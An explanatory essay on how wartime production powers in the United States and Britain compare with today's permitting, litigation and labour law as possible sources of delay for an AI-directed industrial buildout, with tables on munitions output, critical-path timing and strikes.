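# Wartime state powers and peacetime legal delay: how law affects the speed of an AI-directed industrial buildout

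## What is an AI-directed production ramp, and where can law slow it?

A production ramp is a rapid, sustained rise in the output of a good or an industry. In an AI-directed ramp, AI systems would draw up designs, order parts and manage building sites, while people and, increasingly, robots did the physical work. No country has seen one yet. Forecasters who expect one often point to the Second World War as evidence that factories can change over and multiply their output within a few years. But wartime governments could take land at once and tell manufacturers whose orders to fill first. A ramp that began today would start under ordinary law, with its zoning boards, environmental studies, lawsuits and safety rules.

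The usual measure of a ramp is its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If yearly output multiplies by *m*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *m*, so output that quadruples every year doubles every six months. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that production of humanoid robots was doubling at that rate in 2025, at about 16,000 machines a year. Production of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years. They distrust the humanoid doubling time because doubling is easy from a few hundred units and most buyers so far want the machines for research or marketing.

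An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems doing AI research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the phrase to a computing pioneer of the 1960s, who expected that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". AI already does part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, although people were still better at choosing the goals and no system could yet design its own successor. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research paper, describes two reinforcing loops. Better technology in one field speeds research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The second loop runs through the ordinary economy,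 where building law applies.

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production, caused by AI and robots building more factories and robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) expects it to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, because desk work is easier to automate and a finished AI model can run in millions of copies at once, whereas a finished robot design needs years of factory building before there are millions of robots. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for instance through phones that film the work and send back advice as it happens. Robots then replace the human hands and build more robots, and growth can compound. Machines that build on a very small scale come last. For the first stage, Forethought guesses at a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output, from doubling what each worker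 makes, tripling output through better-run firms and doubling the number of manual workers.

An AI-directed ramp covers that first stage and the start of the second. Forethought brings in law at this point, conceding that the speed of the change "will depend on human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects that physical output will double about every year once machines do all the work. People disagree about how soon any of this will happen. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR thinks that AI systems able to run their own mines, factories and robots are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never come.

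### The wartime comparison

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares a robot buildout to World War II, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. The world's car plants now produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. Todd estimates that converting half of that capacity to 80-kilogram robots could yield roughly a billion robots a year, a rate the plants could perhaps reach in under five years. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, centres on the same conversion, "except faster" because superintelligent AI runs it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, commented on the forum copy of Todd's article that the war was "the right comparison" for a ramp that humans run without such help.

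In Denain and Rivière's figures, the annual growth factor of US fighter output rose from 1.25 to 2.8 in wartime. But they add that wartime governments could redirect entire industries on their own authority, and they leave open whether such cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to the growth of robot production. The cases could be too pessimistic because demand for machines that replace manual labour could be larger than any war order.

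Historians of the period disagree about how much the coercion mattered. *World War II and the American Automobile Industry* (2015), an article on the history blog Automobile and American Life, describes Detroit's conversion as "neither voluntary nor expedient". By contrast, Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, says that President Roosevelt did not nationalise the car factories, and that the government got its weapons by financing privately operated plants and guaranteeing to buy their output. Both accounts can be true, because the U.S. Congress's *Second War Powers Act* (1942) let the president require a firm to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. Firms also knew that seizure was possible. *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*, from the National WWII Museum, recounts how Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the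 retailer Montgomery Ward in April 1944 after its head, Sewell Avery, refused a union contract that the War Labor Board had ordered.

*AI 2027* also assumes relief from peacetime law. Its robot economy grows in special economic zones where "red tape is waived", and this waiver takes the place of wartime powers in keeping the buildout at wartime speed. Whether a government could waive those rules without a war is a legal question as much as an industrial one.

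### Four kinds of legal friction

Legal friction is the time, cost or uncertainty that approvals, reviews, lawsuits and ongoing rules add to a project. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists regulation and factory build times as bottlenecks on automation, separate from bottlenecks on AI progress such as scarce computing power. But regulation can also slow AI progress, because computing power depends on data centres, which need permits.

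A consent is a permission that the builder must hold before going ahead. A US data centre needs consents mostly from state and local government, plus some federal approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Lawyers writing on LexBlog list zoning, building, noise, traffic and grading approvals from the locality, and air, water-withdrawal, wastewater and hazardous-waste permits from the state. The builder also needs the landowner's agreement. An owner who will not sell can block a site unless a government uses eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

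A review is a study that an agency must finish before it decides. The main American one comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Some states, including California, have their own "little NEPA" laws. Under NEPA, an agency can approve a project even if the study is unfavourable, so the direct effect of a review is mostly delay.

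Litigation can follow either of these or occur without them. Some plaintiffs ask for judicial review, a court's examination of whether an agency's decision, such as a permit, was lawful. Others sue the builder. In disputes over data centres and water, Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) found that plaintiffs relied on federal environmental statutes, nuisance and state tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Most of those claims concerned pollution from construction or cooling water, although communities also worry about how much water the sites consume.

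Continuing rules apply to a plant for as long as it runs. For a factory, the important ones are labour law, which governs how long people may work and what an employer must negotiate with a union, and machine-safety law, which governs how close a robot may come to a person. Labour law would apply from the first day an AI system directed thousands of workers through their phones, long before anyone had built a robot factory.

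In 1942 Congress dealt with three of the four sources of legal delay. Officials could occupy land as soon as they filed a petition to condemn it, "notwithstanding any other law". A firm that broke a private contract because it was obeying a government priority owed no damages. The secretaries of war and the navy could have inspectors waive the navigation and vessel-inspection laws. Congress had no environmental review requirement to waive, because NEPA did not become law until 1970. Comparisons with wartime therefore reflect both the emergency powers that existed then and the law that has accumulated since. A government that revived every power of 1942 would still have to decide how to handle the newer statutes.

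### The critical path

How much a legal process slows a project depends less on its length than on whether it lies on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the finishing date. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. A step off that path has float, the time it can slip before the finishing date moves.

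Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre's permits take two years, its transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage the site can use, take three years to arrive, and all other work fits within those periods. If the developer applies for the permits and orders the transformers on the same day, the site opens after three years. Abolishing the permits would not open it any sooner, because they have a year of float, meaning they could take a year longer without delaying the opening.

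Now suppose the developer cannot order the transformers until the permit comes through, perhaps because the bank will not lend before then. The two periods add up to five years, and abolishing the permits saves two. In other cases, the developer can order partway through the permit period. In general, if the order goes out *s* years after the start, the site opens after the permit period or *s* plus the transformer period, whichever is longer.

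| Illustrative case | Years with permits | Years without permits | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and order start on the same day | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Order can go out after one year | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Order must wait for the permit | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Same-day start, but transformers take only one year | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters most for an AI-directed ramp. It has the same two-year permits as the first row, where they caused no delay, but here they delay the project by a year because transformers are made faster. If AI speeds up the physical work and the law stays the same, legal steps that used to run alongside that work without delaying it will move onto the critical path one after another. Measurements of permit delays today could therefore understate how much permits would delay a much faster buildout.

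Electricity supply often determines how soon a data centre can open. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can typically build a data centre in less time than a new power plant or other electrical infrastructure. Faster approval of the power supply could therefore save much more time than a faster building permit. Some developers have told the Service that generating power on site would be quicker than getting it from the grid, because it avoids certain regulatory processes that apply to utility-owned plants.

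That shortcut can lead to lawsuits. On 14 April 2026 the civil-rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued Elon Musk's AI company xAI and a subsidiary, alleging that they powered the Colossus 2 data centre in South Memphis with 57 portable gas turbines that lacked the required air permits. The suit, described in Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*, seeks substantial penalties.

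### Delay, ceiling and cancellation

Friction on the critical path can delay a ramp, impose a ceiling on it, or cancel a project. A delay makes the ramp start later without changing its speed. A ceiling lets it start on time but lowers the maximum rate at which a plant may produce or an industry may grow.

Denain and Rivière make a similar distinction for physical constraints. Factory construction delays the start, since a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision reducers, the gearing between a robot's motors and its joints, currently caps output at around 500,000 humanoids a year. In law, a two-year permit process is a delay, while a rule requiring a human attendant at every robot cell is a ceiling, since the number of attendants would limit the number of cells.

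The difference grows with time. If, again for illustration, output would double every year with nothing holding it back, a two-year delay would postpone that growth, while a ceiling would let growth begin at once but stretch the doubling time to two years.

| Output as a multiple of the starting level | No friction | Two-year delay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| After 4 years | 16 | 4 | 4 |
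| After 6 years | 64 | 16 | 8 |

The delay reduces production more than the ceiling does for the first four years, after which the ceiling reduces it more and the gap keeps widening. The delayed ramp always produces a quarter as much as the unhindered one, which is why Binder says a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder treats slow adoption as at worst a delay, and in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* still estimates roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation. This implies that law would not impose much of a ceiling, which needs separate evidence from any claim about how long permits take.

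Developers may cancel a project that no authority has refused. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* warns that a sponsor may have land, incentives and customers lined up, then learn that the power timeline, the water plan or local politics no longer support the deal. It cites Rochester Hills, Michigan, which extended a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building a type of project, while officials rewrote its zoning standards for data centres. A developer whose customer cannot wait out such a delay will drop the site.

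One state's restrictions may still only delay the industry as a whole. Binder argues that if regulation keeps the robots out of one US state, the build-out will move to a neighboring one. The argument is plausible for data centers and factories, which can go in many places, but weaker for mines and transmission lines, which are tied to particular locations. Even a factory that moves needs new approvals and a new place in the queue for power.

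## Which powers did governments use to speed production in wartime, and how much did each contribute?

US munitions output, measured at constant prices, was twenty times as high in 1943 as in 1940. The government gained its strongest powers over industry partway through that rise, in the months after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so comparing output before and after is one way to judge how much the powers mattered. The yearly estimates below come from the War Production Board, the federal agency that directed war industry from January 1942, as reprinted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

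| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars at 1943 costs) | Multiple of the year before | Doubling time at that rate | Powers new that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – | – | Priority for army and navy orders, from June |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 7 to 8 months | Wider priority ratings, First War Powers Act (18 December) |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 6 months | Second War Powers Act, end of civilian car production, price control |
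| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 | 14 months | Controlled Materials Plan |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 8 years | – |

Output tripled in 1941, when the country was at peace for all but the last three weeks. It grew fastest in 1942, when the government gained most of its wartime powers, but factories begun in 1940 and 1941 were also coming into use. Growth was already slowing by mid-1943, when the government first had a working system for rationing metal.

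### Orders placed before Pearl Harbor

Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, date the start of the build-up to the mid-1930s, when the navy began to expand. In 1938 France and Britain placed large orders for combat aircraft, which gave American makers a reason to enlarge their plants. In the summer of 1940, after Germany invaded France, Congress authorised more than $6.5 billion of military spending, and the War Department started ordering supplies for an army of two million before a draft existed. Before Pearl Harbor, Congress had already authorised every American fleet carrier and battleship that fought in the war. By then about 15% of US industrial production was going to war, according to the government's history of its war administration, on ibiblio.

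These early orders mattered because factories were slow to respond. Cancian and colleagues estimate that aircraft and engines took roughly two years to go from design to quantity production. When the Germans attacked, France had received only a third of the $300 million of planes and engines it had ordered since 1938. Many of the weapons that appeared in 1942 therefore came from decisions made before the government had much power to compel production. Even so, US forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944, some three and a half years after the 1940 spending.

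### Public money and looser contracting rules

Critics attacked the aluminium company Alcoa for being slow to add capacity at first. It began building once the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that paid for war factories, offered contracts with good profits and little risk, and its output tripled between 1941 and 1943. According to Cancian and colleagues, the country added industrial capacity mainly in this way, with the government paying for large plants and private contractors running them. Newcomers also benefited. Richard Reynolds used a federal loan to enter aluminium refining, and the builder Henry Kaiser moved into ships, magnesium, steel and aircraft. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the episode a gold rush and note that corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942.

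Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, the U.S. Congress' *First War Powers Act, 1941* (1941) allowed the president to authorise war agencies to make and amend contracts without regard to the laws that normally governed them. Roosevelt (1941) did so nine days later in *Executive Order 9001*. The army, the navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, no longer had to advertise a contract, invite competing bids or demand a bond from the builder. They could sign a letter of intent as a binding agreement and pay any share of the price in advance, so a contractor could start work before the two sides had settled the terms. Profit limits stayed, and so did the ban on paying a contractor its costs plus a percentage of them, a formula that rewards waste.

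### Priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

A priority rating fixed an order's place in a manufacturer's queue. Officials graded contracts A, B or C, with ten numbered steps in each letter, and a factory had to finish an A-1 order before an A-2. Officials marked nearly everything A-1 because they risked blame if a contract they had rated lower ran late. Prime contractors, who could rate their own subcontracts, did the same. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation," in which so many orders hold the top rating that factories can't use it to decide which to fill first. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten sub-grades, and they later added higher grades, up to AAA.

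In the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, the U.S. Congress backed the ratings system with fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, and let the president allocate any scarce material or facility on any conditions he thought necessary. But penalties could not stop the inflation of ratings, because the officials issuing them were causing it. The War Production Board next tried the Production Requirements Plan, under which firms reported their contracts and stocks and the board decided what each could buy. The board had too few staff to process the returns, and Time magazine blamed the plan's failure on "its own red tape".

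Its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, designed it, and the board announced it in November 1942. It worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the navy or the War Department, told the board how much of each metal it needed. There were seven of these agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) lists fourteen by the following year.
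2. The board compared the requests with expected supply, cut them, and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors, each share carrying a number that served as a ration ticket.
4. Contractors passed the numbers to subcontractors along with their orders, until they reached the mill, which shipped metal against them.

Allotting tonnages works better than issuing ratings because the tonnages have to add up to roughly what the mills can make, whereas an office can issue any number of A-1 ratings. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of 15.4 million, and the board allotted about 85% of what they requested.

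Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to have won the production war, though many historians credit it with doing so. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, by which time munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They tested the monthly output figures for changes in trend and found that growth in most categories sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Between those dates, only ammunition sped up again, in February 1943, before the trial began. After allowing for unemployment, they estimated that the plan had a positive effect on growth in every category except aircraft, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

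Meanwhile, metal was becoming easier to get. In the plan's first compulsory quarter, the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received, which suggests the ration tickets had little value. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, as orders fell. The Maritime Commission's shipyards, heavy users of carbon steel, raised output per hour by about 12% between July 1943 and their peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that as the most the plan could have added there, and think long production runs explain most of the gain.

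Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that firms changed their behaviour as soon as they heard of the plan in November 1942, because the board had little credibility left and because a firm that expects rationing has good reason to hoard. I find this convincing, but it counts against only this one plan.

Priority ratings and the duty to accept defence orders were both in force when production grew fastest, but the tests do not cover either power. The rating system could not rank tanks against bombers, but it may still have put both ahead of consumer goods.

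### The end of civilian car production, and price control

Early in 1942 the government ordered carmakers to stop building civilian cars, and the last were built that February. The order released steel, machine tools and workers, and left the companies with no peacetime business to protect. Its effect on output is hard to isolate. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found a break in trend after Pearl Harbor in every major category of the board's index except combat and motor vehicles. They point out that this category includes trucks, which the army could buy from existing civilian lines. It also leaves out the aircraft parts that carmakers made, so it understates what the conversion achieved.

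According to ibiblio's *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, war production rose from 2% of total output in 1939 to 40% in 1943, and nearly all of it came from economic growth and a fall in civilian investment, so most of it did not come from converting civilian factories. Consumption after inflation kept rising, although the economic historian Robert Higgs distrusts the wartime prices used in such figures. The country could do this because its economy had so much slack, with unemployment at almost 10% in 1941 and below 2% by 1943, according to EBSCO. An economy already at full employment would have had to take far more from its consumers.

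The Office of Price Administration, which gained statutory powers in early 1942, capped prices and ran consumer rationing. EBSCO credits wartime controls with holding inflation to the low single digits. That fits 1944 and 1945 better than 1942 and 1943, when consumer prices rose about 11% and 6%. Price caps did not directly increase output, but they kept higher steel prices from absorbing government spending. At the capped price, buyers wanted more steel than the mills could make, so price control also required officials to ration materials.

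### Plant seizures

The US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the war, by WestExec's count, although the Roosevelt administration disliked doing it. In June 1941, before the US entered the war, Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over and run a North American Aviation plant where workers were on strike, citing only his general powers as president and commander in chief.

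The best-known seizure target, Montgomery Ward, handled two-fifths of US mail-order business, according to Lawfare, and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by presenting itself as essential to the war. In 1942 its head, Avery, accepted a union deal only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. When Avery refused another in 1944, Roosevelt seized the company under the Smith–Connally Act, a 1943 law on wartime labour disputes, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office, according to the National WWII Museum. Roosevelt promised in *Executive Order 9438* (1944) to return the business within sixty days of its regaining its earlier efficiency. But the company kept refusing, and the government seized it again on 27 December (HISTORY.com, *FDR seizes control of Montgomery Ward*, 2009).

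Seizures kept existing plants running but built no new ones. Their effect on firms that were never seized is harder to judge, because the possibility of seizure gave owners a reason to settle.

### Taking land in a week or two

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, needed very large sites quickly. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the War Department ordered the purchase of land on 29 September 1942. On 6 October it petitioned to condemn 56,200 acres, and the court granted possession at once, according to the Manhattan District's official history (1947). The first owners received notice to leave on 15 November. Work on the administration building began later that month, two months after the order, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site*. The Army's contractor had been drawing up plans since late June, when the Army tentatively chose the site, so design did not have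 to wait for the land.

At Hanford, Washington, the government took possession of the land fifteen days after approval. The Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943) dates the approval to 8 February 1943 and the petition for 193,833 acres to 23 February, the same day the government took possession. Construction followed that spring. About 1,500 residents had 30 to 90 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, and the Army barred the tribes who had always used the land from returning. Outside the construction area, many owners could stay until November to harvest their crops.

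Paying for the land took much longer. In March 1944, more than a year after the Army moved in, *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington* (Groves, 1944) reported final payment on only 110 of about 1,200 condemned tracts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more judges to clear the cases. Juries were awarding far more than the government's appraisers had offered. At Oak Ridge, the first trial ended in a verdict of $22,000 against an appraisal of $15,000, and a House subcommittee investigated the owners' complaints.

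These disputes did not delay construction because the Army took possession of the land immediately. The owners could still sue over the price, but any delay in settling it fell on them instead of the project.

### Did the government suspend permitting?

Much of the law that slows large US projects today did not exist during the Second World War, so the government did not have to suspend it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies' decisions in court, dates from 1946, and NEPA from 1970. Before 1946, courts reviewed some agency decisions under a mix of separate statutes and older remedies.

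The government mostly set aside its own rules. Besides the contracting laws, these included civil-service rules, which Congress in 1940 let the War Department bypass when hiring construction engineers. The Second War Powers Act let federal regulators waive permits and licences for trucking firms, but the regulators' new directions to truckers could not override state limits on vehicle size and weight. The clause in the First War Powers Act that suspends all conflicting laws applies only to the part of the Act on reorganising government agencies.

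Roosevelt also chose to keep some rules. Executive Order 9001 kept four labour laws in force for government contracts, including rules on overtime and local wage rates on building sites, and it banned racial discrimination by contractors.

The closest thing to a general permit waiver was the clause that let officials occupy condemned land regardless of other laws. It covered only land that the government was taking for war purposes, so it did not exempt companies building on their own land.

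### Britain's broader powers

Britain took wider powers than the United States, and took them earlier. Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in August 1939, days before the war, and in May 1940 it extended the Act in a single day so that ministers could direct people as well as property. The American War Manpower Commission never had the power to draft civilian workers. But Britain also relied on public money before it relied on compulsion. From 1936 the government paid for "shadow factories", aircraft plants that car companies managed. Britain did not generally require planning permission until an Act of 1947, so British wartime builders, like American ones, worked before much of the modern law existed.

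### Coercion, public money or existing capacity?

The case for central planning draws heavily on the journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote in 1951 that the Controlled Materials Plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Janeway compared the yearly totals for 1942 and 1943, which don't show that most of the rise came before the plan was compulsory.

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* credits businessmen such as Kaiser and William Knudsen of General Motors with speeding up production. *People, ideas, machines X* (Cummings, 2025), a set of notes on the book, summarises its argument that changes made in 1940 and 1941 produced the surge of 1942, and that shipyards cut the time to build a ship from half a year to five days. Five days was a one-off record, set with much of the ship assembled beforehand, but building times did fall a long way.

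Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) puts the state at the centre, as investor, plant owner and regulator, and argues that business leaders later played down its role. Wilson and Herman disagree more about who deserves the credit than about what happened. Kaiser's yards and Alcoa's new smelters had private managers and public money, and probably could not have expanded so fast without both.

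In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field argues that manufacturing productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell during the war, and that the country's productive strength dated from before it. The economist Simon Kuznets had estimated at the time that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian ones had been in 1939. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that output per worker in munitions rose quickly until the autumn of 1943. This need not contradict Field or Kuznets, because a new tank plant could improve every month and still be less efficient than the tractor factory whose workers it had hired.

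Output tripled in 1941 through government purchase orders and public finance, with only a weak priority system behind them. This is the strongest evidence against giving coercion the main credit, but it does not show what would have happened in 1942 if carmakers had been free to keep selling cars to a public with money to spend. Land is the only case in which the documents show fairly directly how much time compulsion saved. The Army had possession within about two weeks, while most of the condemned tracts at Hanford still had no final price more than a year later.

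## How was labour directed in wartime, and what does peacetime labour law allow?

The US Army could take possession of a farm within two weeks, but no American official could order a civilian to leave a shop for a shipyard. The government steered workers indirectly, through the threat of the draft, controls on hiring, and limits on pay and strikes.

### The draft and its deferments

The draft took 10,110,104 men between November 1940 and October 1946, according to the Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics*. It also shaped the civilian workforce, because a man could get an occupational deferment while he stayed in essential work. Some 6,500 local boards decided on deferments, and the national headquarters had only loose control over the boards.

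Farming gained the most from draft deferments. In November 1942 Congress told draft boards to defer any man needed for essential farm work until they could find a replacement. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of the government's history of its war administration, counts 2.1 million farm deferments by September 1943, against 1.5 million in all other industries. That was 47% of farm workers aged 18 to 44 and 7% of workers that age in other industries.

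Officials also tried to use the draft to push men into war work. In February 1943 they listed occupations, mostly in luxury manufacturing and services, that would no longer qualify for deferment. Men who stayed in them after 1 April could be called up even if they had families to support. Congress objected strongly, and the draft authorities withdrew the list in December. Under a December 1944 rule, draft boards could reclassify a deferred man for immediate service if he left his job without their consent. The army had inducted about 45,000 men under this rule by June 1945. It usually offered them their old jobs back after a short time in camp, and few refused.

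### What the War Manpower Commission could order

Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to coordinate the supply of workers, and gave it power over hiring that December. It ran the public employment offices and could regulate recruitment in areas with severe shortages. It could not assign workers to jobs, set their wages or stop the army and navy from placing contracts in crowded cities.

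The War Manpower Commission's main tool was a certificate of availability. Under local plans, employers in essential industries agreed not to hire a worker from another essential plant unless he had a certificate from his old employer or the employment office. Officials gave them out freely. In November 1943 they refused 2.3% of requests around San Francisco and 8.3% in Los Angeles, and a worker who could not get one could arrange to be fired.

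From September 1943 the Commission also set a maximum workforce for each plant in the main West Coast cities and sent job seekers to the most urgent plants first. Workers kept quitting at about the same rate. *Allocating Labor Supply* credits the programme mainly with making military buyers consider labour before placing contracts, so that some new work went elsewhere. Early in 1945 the Commission tried to force workers to move by lowering the maximum at less essential plants, but relatively few transferred. The new jobs were often worse, and with the war nearly over, workers did not want to leave permanent jobs for temporary ones.

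### Hours, wages and the no-strike pledge

In February 1943 Roosevelt set a minimum wartime working week of 48 hours, which *Executive Order 9607* (Truman, 1945) ended two weeks after Japan's surrender. The average manufacturing week rose by about a fifth, from 37.3 hours in May 1940 to 45.3 in May 1943, though part of that rise came before Roosevelt's order. Workers could still earn overtime pay after 40 hours a week, but Roosevelt capped the premium at time and a half.

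Union and business leaders promised in December 1941 that there would be no strikes or lockouts during the war. A month later Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board, with members from unions, employers and the public, to settle the disputes that remained. Its decisions were final, and the government could seize a plant to enforce them. *Mobilizing Labor*, another chapter of the same official history, describes the result as a virtual suspension of collective bargaining.

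In July 1942 the Board ruled that steelworkers' hourly pay could rise to 15% above its January 1941 level, roughly matching the rise in living costs up to May 1942. This "Little Steel formula" became the general limit on wages, although the Board also allowed paid holidays, night-shift premiums and higher rates for the worst-paid. From October 1942 the Board controlled all wage increases, even voluntary ones, and as a rule it would not approve a raise just to attract workers. Employers therefore lost their usual way of filling jobs, and the Commission had no power to fill the jobs for them. This did limited damage because munitions pay had already risen well above pay elsewhere.

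### Strikes and quitting

After a series of coal strikes, the U.S. Congress (1943) passed the Smith–Connally Act over Roosevelt's veto. A union in a dispute serious enough to interrupt war production had to notify the government, and its members had to keep working for 30 days. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that runs union elections, then held a secret ballot on whether to strike. Once the government had seized a plant, anyone who encouraged a strike there risked a year in prison, but stopping work was not itself an offence.

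Roosevelt objected that the notice rule could force a union leader who was trying to prevent a strike to start a strike ballot (reprinted in Lawyers, Guns & Money, *This Day in Labor History*, 2024). In 1944 workers voted to strike in 271 of 317 ballots, but only 69 strikes followed (Crowther, *Strikes and Lockouts in 1944*, 1945). This was partly because unions used the ballots to press government agencies for quicker and better decisions, according to Time's *Labor Effective Answer*.

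The table combines Crowther's strike figures with rates of quitting in manufacturing from *Mobilizing Labor*.

| Year | Strikes and lockouts | Average length (days) | Working time lost | Workers quitting per 100, in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2,508 | 20.9 | 0.10% | 0.66 |
| 1941 | 4,288 | 18.3 | 0.32% | 1.31 |
| 1942 | 2,968 | 11.7 | 0.05% | 2.36 |
| 1943 | 3,752 | 5.0 | 0.15% | 4.45 |
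| 1944 | 4,956 | 5.6 | 0.09% | – |

The no-strike pledge shortened strikes but did not make them rare. There were more strikes in 1944 than in any earlier year on record, though national unions authorised few of the wartime stoppages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Coal accounted for over 69% of the idle time in 1943, according to the BLS report *Strikes in 1943* (1944). These figures understate the loss because they leave out factories that closed when a strike elsewhere cut off their parts.

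Quitting was harder to control. The monthly quit rate reached 6.29 per 100 workers in September 1943, and counting dismissals and departures for the army, factories were losing workers at a rate of almost 100% a year. Boeing's Seattle plant hired 250,000 people between June 1940 and June 1943, when it had 39,000 on its payroll.

### Why Britain went further

British ministers gained the power to direct labour in May 1940. By mid-1945, officials had used it to issue about 1.09 million orders to take particular jobs, and some 762,000 of these sent men to building and civil engineering work, often on remote sites. Officials needed few orders in other industries, because most people accepted the job they were offered, knowing that the ministry could compel them. Under the Essential Work Order of 1941, workers in listed firms could not quit without permission, and employers could not dismiss them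 without permission except for serious misconduct. Employers also had to guarantee a weekly wage. A minister told the UK Parliament (1945) that the order covered 8.7 million people in September 1945.

Britain revived some of this control in peacetime, in October 1947, but barely used it. According to an answer in the UK Parliament (1948), officials had directed 15 people to essential work by the end of 1947, not counting farm workers and miners ordered to stay in their industries.

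Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but unions and employers both opposed it and the bill died in committee. In February 1945 the House passed a narrower bill that would have frozen draft-age men in essential jobs, but the House and Senate had still not agreed on a text when the war in Europe ended. According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, perhaps the main reason for the failure was that labour shortages never held back production enough to force Congress to act. About 9 million people were unemployed in July 1940, and the number of women in the labour force rose by nearly 5 million in the next three years. High wages in war industries and pressure from the draft moved most of these people into work without a government order.

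An AI-directed buildout that began near full employment would have no such reserve of workers. But it might create one if AI replaced office workers before robots could do manual work, since some of the displaced workers would need other jobs.

### What peacetime law allows a builder

A builder today can offer any wage above the legal minimum, which the War Labor Board would not have allowed. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, most hourly workers earn time and a half after 40 hours a week, but the Act sets no maximum hours for adults. A builder can therefore use 60-hour weeks to finish sooner, but each one costs as much as 70 hours at the normal rate, which raises the average cost of an hour's work by about 17%.

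Strikes are a larger risk. Federal law protects most private-sector workers who strike, and under the Taft–Hartley Act (U.S. Congress, 1947) they are still employees while on strike. Employers may hire replacements, but they would struggle to find enough electricians for a large site. If a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety, the president can ask a court to halt it for up to 80 days, as George W. Bush did in 2002 after employers locked out dockworkers at West Coast ports. After that the stoppage can resume, and there is no equivalent of the War Labor Board to impose terms on the two sides.

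Builders can get something close to the wartime pledge by contract. A project labour agreement, signed with the building unions before work starts, sets pay and conditions for a whole site and usually bans strikes and lockouts. In 2022 President Biden ordered federal agencies to require such agreements on most federal building projects worth $35 million or more. Private developers sign them by choice. Critics object that the agreements raise costs and put off non-union contractors, but a developer in a hurry may think a guarantee against strikes is worth the extra money.

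Licensing limits who can do electrical work. Most US states license electricians, and others leave it to cities and counties. Apprenticeships usually take four or five years, so someone who starts in 2027 will not qualify until 2031 or later. In January 2025 the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that construction would need 439,000 workers that year beyond its normal hiring. The group represents employers, who have an interest in stressing shortages. But government projections also point to strong demand, with around 80,000 openings for electricians each year over the coming decade, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

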